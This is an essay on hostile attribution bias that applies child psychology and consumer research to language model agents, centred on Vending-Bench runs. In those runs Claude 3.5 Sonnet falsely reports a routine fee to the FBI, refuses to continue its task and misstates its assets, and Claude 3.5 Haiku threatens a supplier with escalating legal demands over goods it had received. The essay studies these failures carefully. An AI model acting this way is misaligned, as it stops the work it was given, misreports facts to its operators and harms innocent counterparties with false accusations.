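# How language model agents attribute hostile intent to ordinary commercial friction

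## Hostile attribution in people, and how to recognise it in an agent

Language model agents now buy, sell and write emails for people and firms, and some of them mistake ordinary business problems for deliberate wrongdoing. One agent running a simulated vending business concluded that a $2 daily fee was a crime and reported it to the FBI.

A language model is a program that produces text, piece by piece, from the text it already has. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to send an email or check a bank balance, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next step. Everything around the model is called its scaffolding, which includes the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, any memory files and any check that stops a bad action before it happens. The model can use only a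 limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a job that runs for weeks, the context window may no longer include an email from the first day when that email becomes relevant. The trace is the log of messages, reasoning text and tool calls. It is usually the best available evidence of why an agent did something, although the reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that produced the action.

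Dealing with a counterparty, the other party to a deal, involves commercial friction. Parcels run late, banks charge fees and emails go unanswered, usually without anyone meaning harm. A hostile attribution is the judgement that the other party caused a bad outcome in order to harm or cheat. This judgement is sometimes correct, and an agent that never reached it would make the opposite error, over-trust. Hostile attribution *bias* is a tendency to make the judgement when the evidence is ambiguous or points to an innocent cause. Psychologists have studied the bias for more than forty years, mostly in children.

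### Milk, puzzles and aggressive boys

Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo coined the term in 1980. They showed aggressive boys aged 10 to 16 photographs of people, and a subgroup consistently saw hostility in the photographs, even where the cues were unclear or friendly.

Kenneth Dodge, a psychologist at Duke University, came to the same idea after a treatment failed, as he recounts in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). In the 1970s many researchers thought that aggressive children could not see a situation from another person's side. Dodge taught that skill to aggressive 12-year-old boys in a randomised trial, and it had no effect on their behaviour. He later concluded that aggressive children detect hostile intentions better than most children do, but find it hard to detect benign intentions and believe in them.

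His 1980 dissertation tested this on boys aged 7 to 12, half of them chronically aggressive. In one study he asked each boy to imagine a mishap, such as another child spilling milk on his lap, then to explain why it happened and what he would do. Boys who read the act as hostile said in 60% of cases that they would retaliate, compared with 26% for boys who read it as an accident. The aggressive boys read the act as hostile more often, but only in 25% of cases, compared with 17% for the others.

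The other study used a real provocation. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, then took a break and heard a recording over an intercom that he took to be a rival entering his room. He then heard a crash, and his puzzle was ruined. Dodge varied only the words before and after the crash. In one version the rival announced that he would mess the puzzle up. In another he tried to help and was dismayed to drop it. In the ambiguous version he remarked on how much the boy had done and said nothing after the crash. The experimenter then left the boy alone with the rival's puzzle and filmed him.

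| What the boy overheard | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Other boys who retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| Open hostility | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous remark | 20% | 7% |
| Clear accident | 0% | 0% |

So the two groups behaved much alike when they knew what the rival intended, but differently when they didn't. The first thing to check in an agent case is therefore how clear the evidence was. An agent that accuses a supplier while the courier's apology is in its context window is making a cruder mistake than Dodge's aggressive boys made, because they held back entirely when the harm was plainly an accident.

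### Six steps from a late parcel to an angry email

In 1986, Dodge set out a general account of how people get from an event to a response, and he revised it with Nicki Crick in 1994. Their social information processing model has six steps. To illustrate them, suppose an agent buys stock for a small shop, and a parcel that a supplier promised for Tuesday still hasn't arrived on Thursday.

1. **Encoding.** The agent picks up some cues and misses others. It registers the promised date, the empty shelf and the supplier's silence since Monday. A courier's notice about a flooded road is also in the inbox, unopened.
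2. **Interpretation.** The agent settles on a meaning for those cues. Perhaps the courier is late, or perhaps the supplier has kept the money.
3. **Goal.** It could aim to get the stock, recover the payment or punish the supplier.
4. **Possible responses.** It could ask for a tracking number, buy the goods elsewhere, or threaten to go to the police.
5. **Choice.** It weighs what each response would probably bring about.
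6. **Action.** It sends the email.

Hostile attribution happens chiefly at the interpretation step, but an agent can go wrong earlier by missing relevant information. If it never opens the courier's notice, it will think theft more likely than it should. Similarly, in a long-running study that Dodge helped to lead, children whose answers to 24 short stories showed less attention to the relevant cues were also rated as more aggressive by teachers and classmates.

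The later steps matter too, because a hostile reading does not have to lead to a hostile act. Dodge and Judy Garber compared aggressive children with depressed ones and found that both groups tended to see malice in ambiguous provocations. The aggressive children thought hitting back was a good response and easy to do. The depressed children thought it was a bad response and one they could not manage, and they preferred to withdraw. An agent might likewise write in its reasoning text that the supplier is a thief and then send a civil request for a tracking number.

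Crick and Dodge were describing people, and nothing establishes that a language model goes through their six steps internally. The steps are still useful as a checklist for reading an agent's trace, covering what information the agent had, what it wrote about the other party's motives, which options it listed, and what it finally did.

### Measuring the bias

Most studies use vignettes, short stories in which something bad happens to the reader and the other person's motive is unclear. For adults, one of the most widely used sets is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which has fifteen vignettes. Five involve a clearly deliberate act, five a clear accident and five an act that could be either (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025, *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*). In one vignette, you walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh.

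For each vignette, the respondent writes down why she thinks the other person acted that way and what she would do about it. She also rates how intentional the act was (1 to 6), how angry it would make her (1 to 5), and how much she blames the person (1 to 5). *Retrieval of negative autobiographical memories is associated with hostile attributions*, a study of people with schizophrenia, describes how these answers become three scores.

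- The **hostility** score comes from the written explanation. A rater marks it from 1 (not at all hostile) to 5 (very hostile) and averages across the vignettes. "They were telling jokes" would sit near the bottom, "they were laughing at my clothes" near the top.
- The **blame** score is the average of the three ratings. Someone who answers 5 for purpose, 4 for anger and 4 for blame gets 4.33 for that vignette.
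- The **aggression** score comes from what the respondent says she would do, which a rater again marks from 1 to 5.

Trained raters have to score the written answers, and they agree well but not perfectly. In the data that Lyu and colleagues used, agreement between two raters was 0.80 for hostility and 0.73 for aggression, where 1 is complete agreement.

This design usefully keeps the scores separate, because a person may often see malice in others without acting on it. The blame score is awkward to apply to software, because a third of it is a report of anger.

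*Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias in women?* used another questionnaire, with eight vignettes. In one, someone bumps your arm and you spill your coffee. Respondents rate four explanations: the person wanted to burn you, wanted to make you look bad, was thinking about a meeting, or did it by accident. The third explanation describes someone pursuing his own ends without meaning any harm, which is an important category in commerce because much business friction is like that. A supplier who ships to a bigger customer first is acting deliberately and out of self-interest, but calling that sabotage is still a hostile attribution.

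No answer to a vignette is wrong, because the teenagers do not exist and there is no fact about why they laughed. "Bias" in this literature mostly means seeing more hostility than other respondents do, rather than more than there is. One can often check an agent's interpretation against the facts, because a delivery record or a contract may show what happened.

### How strong is the link with aggression?

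Aggressive children do attribute hostile intent more than other children, but the difference is modest. Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues (2002), in *Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior*, pooled 41 studies of children and found an average effect of 0.35. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, extended that work to 111 studies and 29,272 participants and found 0.33. Both figures are Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen aggressive child will show a stronger bias than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

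About 69% of the variation around that average came from differences between studies, and the effect was larger in children whose aggression had brought them to a clinic (0.48) than in ordinary samples (0.27). Verhoef and colleagues report an effect of 1.33 for live encounters with a real peer, and take this as a sign that the link grows stronger as a situation becomes more emotionally engaging. They may be right, but the figure rests on two studies with 57 children between them, and the other results fit the idea badly. Stories that children read for themselves gave 0.44, while videos, which one would expect to be more gripping, gave 0.23. A safer conclusion is that answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to conduct in a live exchange. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about agents from a language model's answers to vignettes.

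The link also holds outside the United States. Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, followed 1,299 children from twelve communities in nine countries. They read each child ten vignettes, such as one about being bumped into a puddle while wearing new shoes. When a child thought the other person had done it on purpose, that child predicted reacting aggressively 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the same child thought it was an accident. The difference was in the same direction in all twelve communities. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 1.46 for this comparison, but the percentages imply a ratio of about 6. The percentages seem more reliable because they agree with the paper's overall rate of aggressive answers.

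The share of vignettes in which children saw hostility ranged from 17% in Jinan, China, to 54% in Zarqa, Jordan. Communities with more of the bias did not always have more aggression. Children in Manila had the second-lowest rate of hostile attribution, yet they and their mothers reported a good deal of aggressive behaviour.

These findings don't settle whether hostile attribution causes aggression or the reverse. The puzzle experiment comes closest, because the boys were randomly assigned to recordings, so the difference in retaliation must come from what they thought the rival intended. But researchers can't randomly assign children to be suspicious people, so Dodge and colleagues measured the same children year after year. Hostile attribution in the third year predicted the children's later reports of their own aggression, even after allowing for earlier aggression, but it did not reliably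 predict their mothers' reports. Earlier aggression also predicted later hostile attribution, which makes sense if aggressive children provoke real hostility and learn to expect it. Dodge and colleagues state that their data cannot prove causation.

A weekly diary study by Alsem and colleagues found that aggression rose in the weeks when hostile attribution rose, according to a summary in *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents*. But computer exercises that retrain how people interpret ambiguous cues have shown little effect on aggression reported by people other than the participants, according to *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024).

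### Customers who blame firms

An agent chasing a parcel resembles a dissatisfied customer more than a child in a playground, and consumer researchers have their own account of blame. In *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure* (1984), Valerie Folkes argued that customers' responses to a failure depend on who they think caused it, whether they think that party could have prevented it, and whether they expect it to happen again. Customers who expect the fault to recur prefer a refund to a replacement. Those who think the firm could have prevented it get angry and may want to hurt the firm's business. Folkes and two colleagues later tested this by questioning passengers at an airport whose flights were late. Passengers who thought the airline could have avoided the delay were angrier and more inclined to complain.

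A firm that could have prevented a problem didn't necessarily intend it, though. A warehouse that loses parcels through sloppy labelling deserves the customer's blame, but it hasn't cheated anyone. In a 2010 paper on customer revenge, Grégoire, Laufer and Tripp looked at what happens when customers also judge the firm's motive. They studied people who had complained about firms online, then followed a second group after a service failure. Perceived greed, the belief that the firm was taking advantage of the customer for its own gain, was the strongest predictor of a desire for revenge, ahead of both how unfair the treatment seemed and how much the customer blamed the firm.

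The study also separated direct revenge, such as abusing staff or complaining to make trouble, from indirect revenge behind the firm's back, such as disparaging it to friends or the public. Customers who felt they had power over the firm were more likely to take direct revenge, but feeling powerful made no difference to indirect revenge. The study measured what customers believed about the firms, so it doesn't show how many of the firms really were greedy. Still, it marks the point at which an ordinary complaint, such as "You are late, and you should have planned better", becomes a hostile attribution, such as "You are late because you are stealing from me". People who think in the second way behave differently.

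### A test for agents

Put together, this research suggests three conditions for calling an agent's conduct hostile attribution.

1. An innocent explanation was available to the agent.
2. The agent's text blames some party for acting on purpose.
3. The agent acted on that belief.

The test concerns behaviour and doesn't assume that a model has feelings or anything resembling the anger on the questionnaire. "Belief" here means only a claim that the agent writes down and that fits what it does next.

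The courier's notice counts as "available" if it was in the agent's context window or in an inbox the agent could open. A fact that the agent could have learned only by phone doesn't count if it had no phone. The innocent explanation doesn't have to be true, so an agent can meet all three conditions and still be right about the supplier. It has made a false accusation only if it is wrong and has stated its claim to the supplier or someone else. How often that happens depends partly on the base rate, meaning the share of counterparties in that setting who are dishonest. An accusation based on the same suspicious email is more likely to be wrong in a market where one supplier in a hundred cheats than in one where one in three does.

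A single episode also can't show a bias, because a bias is a tendency. Finding one requires many dealings, preferably with the other side's intent varied while the damage stays the same, as Dodge did with his recordings. Most public cases of agents accusing people are single episodes.

Alarm without blame can be mistaken for hostile attribution. An agent whose parcel is late may write that the business faces collapse, repeat this in capital letters every morning, and send the supplier ten messages in a day. This is escalation, because the demands grow without new evidence, and it may do real harm. But the agent has made no judgement about intent unless it claims that somebody meant to cause the delay. Alarm can turn into blame later, so it helps to find the point in the trace where the agent first blames someone.

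The other is the threat as a bargaining tactic. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that the supplier is probably just busy, and that an accusation of fraud would move the order up the queue. It then sends the accusation. The supplier receives the same email that a suspicious agent would have sent, but this agent is bluffing. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between reactive aggression, which answers a perceived provocation, and proactive aggression, which is a calm means to an end. When Dodge and John Coie watched boys in playgroups over five days, hostile attribution bias correlated with reactive aggression (0.20) but hardly at all with proactive aggression (0.05). However, Verhoef and colleagues found the bias no more closely tied to reactive aggression than to aggression in general, so the distinction is less clear-cut than it first appears.

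Better evidence about the parcel might stop an agent from making threats if it has misread the supplier, but not if it already knows the supplier is innocent and finds the threat useful. We need the trace to distinguish these cases. If only the outgoing email survives, we can call the case only a possible hostile attribution.

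## A $2 daily fee reported to the FBI

The agent that mistook a $2 daily fee for a crime was running a simulated vending machine, in a test that the AI safety company Andon Labs released in February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a language model can keep a simple job going for a long time. Models of that period could answer hard exam questions and write good code, but they often lost the thread in long tasks. A vending machine suited the test because ordering drinks, filling the machine, setting prices and paying rent are each easy, but it is hard to do them for months without making a mistake and then building on it.

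### How the simulated business worked

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine on the site. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. To fill them, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each firm. The agent orders by sending the quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email once they are in storage. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products.

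Software can't put cans into a machine, so a second agent, called the sub-agent, does the physical jobs. It restocks the machine from storage, collects the cash, changes prices and reports what is in the slots. The main agent instructs it in ordinary English and reads its report. The main agent never sees the machine, and if restocking fails, it gets only an error.

Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether it has new mail. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Whenever the agent writes something without using a tool, the software sends it a line telling it to continue its mission.

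The agent's context window holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). To make up for this, it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled its scratchpad with long daily summaries and never reread them.

In an interview for *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said that the instructions for the simulated suppliers did not make them adversarial. The share of dishonest counterparties was therefore about zero, so an agent that accused anyone of theft was almost certain to be wrong.

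Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model and scored them by final net worth, which is cash in hand plus cash still in the machine plus unsold stock at wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
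| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

Sonnet's average is more than twice the human's, but its runs varied widely. Only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500, and in at least one it sold nothing. A single human run can't show how often people would fail. The person told Backlund and Petersson that going bankrupt would be very unlikely, however many times they tried. That is plausible, but it is only one person's opinion.

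Newer models have since replaced all of these. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, had no breakdown like the one described here, although it too lost money in its worst run. By the time of Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with both founders, newer models regularly lasted the full simulated year in a second version of the test. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Petersson (2026) recalled that Andon Labs came to find vending machines too easy and gave a model a café to manage instead. The old run is still worth studying closely because enough of its trace is public to follow the accusation back to where it started.

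### From a late delivery to a closed business

It was Sonnet's shortest run, at about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered stock, and the confirmation email gave an expected arrival date. First thing that morning, the agent assumed the goods were there, but in the simulation they could arrive later in the day. It could easily have checked by waiting for the delivery email or by looking up its storage inventory with a tool it already had.

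The agent told the sub-agent to restock the machine. The sub-agent reported errors because the storage was empty. The agent treated the errors as a fault in the system, though most people would guess that the parcel hadn't arrived yet, and it kept describing them that way in everything it sent afterwards. If it had asked the sub-agent to try again that afternoon, it would have seen that nothing was broken.

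The agent then wrongly assumed that the business would go bankrupt after ten days without sales. The actual condition was ten days in a row of not paying the fee, so checking the rule would have shown that there was no such deadline. The agent later put its balance at $476, enough to pay the $2 fee for another 238 days.

As a false deadline approached, the agent searched the web for emergency contacts, including a chief executive and a chief technology officer, and then sent an urgent email about imminent collapse to an "Executive Team". Neither that team nor a support team for the vending machine existed. The agent evidently searched because it had no address for these people, which might have prompted it to ask whether they existed.

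About fifty messages later, the agent gave notice that the business was closing because of "complete system failure". Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent wanted to give up and save its remaining money. But the simulation had no procedure for closing the business, so the notice was just an email with no effect. The agent had no sign that the closure had taken effect, such as a reply from whoever charged the fee, but it still went on to record the business as "officially terminated" on 15 February 2025.

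This repeats the mistake about the delivery. In both cases the agent treated a statement that something was going to happen (the goods will arrive on this date, the business is about to close) as proof that it had happened. A restocking error contradicted the first belief, and a $2 charge contradicted the second.

### From a routine charge to a federal crime

The fee continued as usual because the machine was still on its site. The agent emailed "All Departments", alleging unauthorised charges after the termination of its business. It correctly called the charge a "daily fee" in the email. It could have compared the amount with the fee it had been paying since the first day and concluded that the arrangement was still running.

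At message 359, the agent wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an automated theft from the account of a closed business, carried out through a "compromised" vending machine system. When an automatic message told it to continue its mission, it refused, replying that the business was dead, its assets were in the FBI's hands, and the matter was now one for law enforcement. All three claims were false. The FBI had not answered, because the simulation gave it no way to, and the agent still had its money. The agent could have learned both facts by checking its inbox and its bank balance.

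The agent then produced an imitation entry from a federal crime database, which cited the US computer fraud statute and listed $24 as stolen and another $476 as "under attack". These add up to $500, the opening balance, so the agent seems to have counted every dollar gone since the start as stolen, including fees for days when, by its own account, the business was open. It also listed attempts to make it continue the mission as possible crimes, so it now suspected the software's automatic reminder as well as the fee. Later it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics, and its last message was blank.

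Petersson acknowledged in the same interview that the reminders may have been part of the problem, because they repeatedly showed the model the same sentence. The repetition could well explain the later messages. It explains the accusation less well, since the FBI email comes before the first reminder in the published excerpts, though reminders may have started earlier, in parts of the run that the excerpts skip.

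Very little of this affects the score. Sonnet's worst result was $476, the figure the agent quoted in its crime report, so it probably came from the same run. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, had the same worst result, so net worth doesn't show whether an agent that achieved nothing also reported a crime.

### The version on 60 Minutes

Many people know this story from *60 Minutes*, which broadcast it in November 2025, nine months after the paper (Fortune, 2025). CBS News' companion article, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, calls the agent "Claudius" and describes it as the shopkeeper in Anthropic's offices, so readers could easily conclude that a second agent, in a real shop, had also written to the FBI.

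It was the same run, since the email's subject line, the sentence describing the crime and the refusal to carry on all match the trace in the paper word for word. CBS News also places the episode in a simulation, before the office shop opened. But the name Claudius is misleading, because Anthropic gave it to the agent that ran the office shop. That agent used a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas both the founders' paper and their 2026 interview attribute the FBI episode to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

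CBS News reports that the emails to the FBI never went out. This fits the paper, in which the agent tries to report the crime by calling its email tool, but the tool is part of the simulation.

The CBS News broadcast also describes "administrators" telling the agent to continue, as though people were arguing with it, but the messages were automatic. Its story begins with ten days of no sales and a decision to close, leaving out the delivery error and the misread rule. Without those, the agent looks like a business owner who became suspicious after a run of poor sales. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour, told the programme that the agent felt it was being scammed and had a sense of moral responsibility. Something in the model may correspond to that, but the trace can be explained without it, by the agent reasoning from mistaken facts.

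### Was it a hostile attribution?

By the three-part test, yes, with one reservation.

An innocent explanation was available to the agent, which had been paying the fee since the first day and used the fee's ordinary name in its complaint. The agent also acted on its accusation by writing to the FBI and then refusing to work.

The reservation is that the agent's accusation, though false and a hostile attribution, was oddly impersonal. Theft and unauthorised access are deliberate acts, so alleging either one is a claim about intent. But the agent never named a thief. It wrote of an "automated" seizure by a compromised system, and it complained to the very departments that one would expect to be charging the fee, if they had existed. The aggressive boys in Dodge's experiment had a particular rival in mind when they took revenge, while this agent had no suspect, at least until it turned against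 the reminders.

If you cancel a gym membership and the gym keeps taking the monthly payment, you would be right to think it owes you the money. The agent was in the same position, as far as it could tell. It believed the business had closed, so the continuing charge looked wrongful, and ignoring it would have meant neglecting its owner's money. Most of what looks paranoid in the FBI email follows from that belief, which was a factual mistake and involved no hostility.

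Not all of it follows, though, because a charge can be wrongful without being deliberate. The gym may not have processed your letter, it may bill to the end of the month, or you may have written to the wrong address. The last is close to what happened here, since the agent's notice went to people who did not exist. The agent skipped all of these explanations when it went from "this charge is wrong" to "this is a crime", and that step is the hostile attribution.

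The agent made two errors, which need different remedies. An instruction to assume good faith might have led it to send a polite billing query instead of an FBI report, but it would still have believed that it had closed the business, and would still have stopped working. Checking whether the business had really closed would have removed the grounds for any complaint. In Crick and Dodge's six steps, the agent first went wrong at encoding, where it failed to collect the facts, and only later at interpretation.

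The fee was probably not the root cause either. Backlund and Petersson tried the simulation with no daily fee, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It sold no more than it had with the fee, and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Sonnet's machine would still have been empty without a fee, though Sonnet would have had no charge to report.

### Other models made the same mistake and blamed nobody

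Backlund and Petersson describe the delivery error as the usual way for a run to go wrong, in both strong and weak models. What happened after the error varied a good deal.

In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for delivered goods and looked for somebody who could sort the problem out. It then began typing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which the software could not carry out. It kept announcing that it would move on to the next day, and stayed stuck this way for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same delivery error and gave up. It wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and hoping for a miracle, when it still had about half of its starting money in the bank. Both models' responses showed alarm, but neither model accused anyone in the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson published.

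Sonnet didn't always look for someone to blame. In its second-shortest run, it again failed to understand how to stock the machine, but this time made the harmless mistake of attributing the poor sales to a bad location. It started looking into permits and arranging meetings about other sites.

Gemini 2.0 Flash even recovered from its error. It declared that the business had failed and wrote hundreds of messages lamenting its existence in the style of a short story. Then it reread an old delivery email, whose date showed that the goods had arrived *after* its attempt to restock. It tried again, the sub-agent filled the machine, and sales resumed.

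Sonnet may not have been more suspicious than the other models. The comparison with o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro is unfair because, as far as the excerpts show, neither ever believed that it had closed its business, so neither had to explain why a closed business was still paying rent. They might have been just as accusatory in Sonnet's position. Petersson did tell The Cognitive Revolution that all the Anthropic models were very emotional in these situations, while the Gemini models just got depressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior gives this some support, since it threatened a supplier with legal destruction over goods that had in fact arrived.

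To find out, one could copy the trace up to the closure notice, give it to several models, and see how each interprets the next $2 charge. That would hold the provocation constant, as Dodge's recordings did. The original paper has no such test, and its runs, at most five per model, are too few to estimate how often any model would write to the FBI.

### Did the agent run out of memory?

Memory is an obvious possible cause, and it could have failed in two opposite ways. Important information, such as the bankruptcy rule, might have dropped out of the 30,000-token window. Or the window might have held so many old messages that the agent overlooked the ones that mattered.

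Backlund and Petersson looked for a link between full memory and the breakdowns by comparing the average day each model's memory filled up with the average day its sales stopped. If full memories caused the breakdowns, models whose memory filled later should also have kept selling for longer. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled.

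That figure comes from only nine pairs of averages and depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 even though its memory didn't fill until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models rises to about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst scores are identical to the cent, which suggests that its data come from just one run.

However, a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that memory caused the breakdowns. Both dates are in simulated days, and a model that does less each day will tend to reach both of them later, whatever the cause of its breakdown. Seven of the nine models were still selling when their memory filled up, which is better evidence against a simple memory limit.

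In the other experiment, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. Crowding predicts this result. It counts against forgetting, because an agent that fails by forgetting should do better when it can see more of its past. However, the experiment used one small model with five runs per setting, the scores were very uneven, and nobody repeated it with Sonnet.

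The founders seem to have moved towards the crowding explanation. The 2025 paper concluded that the breakdowns did not stem from memory limits. In the 2026 interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that almost their main takeaway was that very full context windows crashed the models, and added that the labs were not yet training models for long contexts. Both statements can be true if the breakdowns come from the amount of text in view rather than the loss of text that falls out of it. But the paper also points out that these models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the 30,000 they received, and that performance declined even with 10,000.

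Sonnet's memory typically filled on day 51, but it may have filled much sooner in the FBI run, which had 1,076 messages in about 18 days, many of them long emails. Forgetting could explain how the agent got the bankruptcy rule wrong, but not its earlier mistake. The agent remembered the promised delivery date and took it to mean that the goods had arrived.

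## A supplier threatened over goods that had arrived

Sonnet never said who was stealing from it, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model running the same simulated business, blamed a supplier called Adrian Everett. Haiku had paid him $272.50 for stock, and he had shipped it. Haiku checked its storage only once, before the delivery arrived, and concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed him every day. According to Backlund and Petersson, the early emails gave him 30 days' notice of legal action, and later ones gradually shortened this to one second.

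### What the agent demanded

The one-second email, signed "John Johnson", contained an itemised claim.

| Demand | Amount | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for undelivered products | $272.50 | The goods were in the agent's storage |
| Daily fees for 77 days | $154.00 | The agent owed these for its machine's site, whatever Everett did |
| "Total business destruction" | $30,500.00 | The business had started with $500 |
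| **Total** | **$30,926.50** | |

The simulation counts unsold stock towards an agent's net worth, so the goods in the refund claim were probably the agent's largest asset by then.

In a later message, the agent counted 124 days and put its losses at $54,520.50. Subtracting the refund and 124 days of fees leaves exactly $54,000 in damages, which had grown by $23,500 in 47 days, or $500 a day. The agent seems to have made up a daily rate and applied it correctly for weeks, so it could evidently still do arithmetic, but it never looked in storage again.

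The agent sent the most extreme messages in the published trace to its sub-agent, which restocks the machine, rather than to Everett. They were instructions to prepare a "nuclear legal intervention" that included a small claims filing, a press release and a social media campaign. The sub-agent couldn't do any of these things. If the agent had asked for an ordinary restock, the sub-agent would have found Everett's goods.

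### A clearer case than the FBI report

The parcel might have arrived after the agent looked, which would be an innocent explanation. The agent could have checked again at any time. The published excerpts don't show whether it opened the delivery email.

The agent also blamed a named party for acting on purpose. It called Everett's replies "deliberately evasive" and later told the sub-agent to document "intentional economic destruction". It acted on the accusation every day, so the run meets all three conditions for a hostile attribution. It also counts as a false accusation, because the agent was wrong and emailed the claim to Everett.

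Backlund and Petersson don't publish Everett's replies, so we can't check how evasive they were. GPT-4o wrote them, and it might well have replied vaguely if it kept receiving furious emails about goods it had already shipped. Vague replies would have been a reason to check the storage, but they wouldn't have been evidence of theft.

The agent was probably not bluffing to get money out of a supplier it knew to be innocent. The orders to the sub-agent repeat the accusation in even stronger language, though Everett would never see them and so they could not frighten him.

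### How the anger could feed itself

In *KODIS* (2025), a collection of role-played disputes between human buyers and sellers, buyers in failed negotiations became angrier after sellers answered anger with anger, and calmed down when sellers didn't. Haiku's supplier had no instructions to be hostile, but the agent's emails still got worse.

One explanation is that the agent was reacting to its own emails. Each email it sent went back into its context window, and after weeks of furious emails to Everett, the likely continuation was another furious email. The record of its one early check of storage had probably dropped out of the context window, since Haiku's memory filled after 32 days on average. Its claim that the goods never came would still have been there, because the agent repeated it daily. No step in the loop required the agent to check again whether the goods had arrived.

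The trace shows that the agent reused its wording. It headed one order to the sub-agent "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION" and used the same heading 462 messages later, with the word "QUANTUM" inserted. We also know from the simulation's design that the agent's emails went back into its context. But we can only infer that the old emails made the new ones angrier, because an agent with a fixed belief that Everett had robbed it might also repeat itself.

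Controlled experiments make the inference more plausible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an old error didn't automatically make a new answer wrong. Even so, models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. Very large models were nearly perfect with a clean record, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

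The exception was a group of Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. They stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such training, so it may have been more vulnerable than many current models. But Sinha and colleagues measured arithmetic errors, and it is a guess that suspicion or tone behaves the same way.

The effect also looks modest for agents in a simulated world. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, paused agents partway through household tasks in a text simulation and inserted one to three failed actions into their history, leaving the simulated house unchanged. This cut the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length did. The extra drop was about the same after three failures as after one, whereas in a runaway spiral it should grow with each failure.

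Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied a problem closer to Haiku's. They had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, and a second model flagged 104 of 729 replies for carrying over a mistake, an assumption or a habit from the assistant's earlier replies. The most common fault was sticking to an earlier assumption or task despite what the user had just said. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the fault disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is partly to be expected, because a model can't repeat a mistake that has been removed from the conversation, but it shows that length alone wasn't the cause.

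### Why nothing reopened the question

Agents often fail to use evidence that would correct them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model read and labelled the traces, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that Haiku's failure to look again was ordinary, even if its emails were unusual.

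Asking the agent to reconsider might not have been enough. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes using a second model to work out what a user had asked for, so that it could correct the first. When the second model could see the first one's replies, the results on two of three tasks were worse than with no correction. Haiku needed to check the stock, because rereading its own emails would have turned up dozens of confident statements that the goods never came.

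### Did the model slip out of character?

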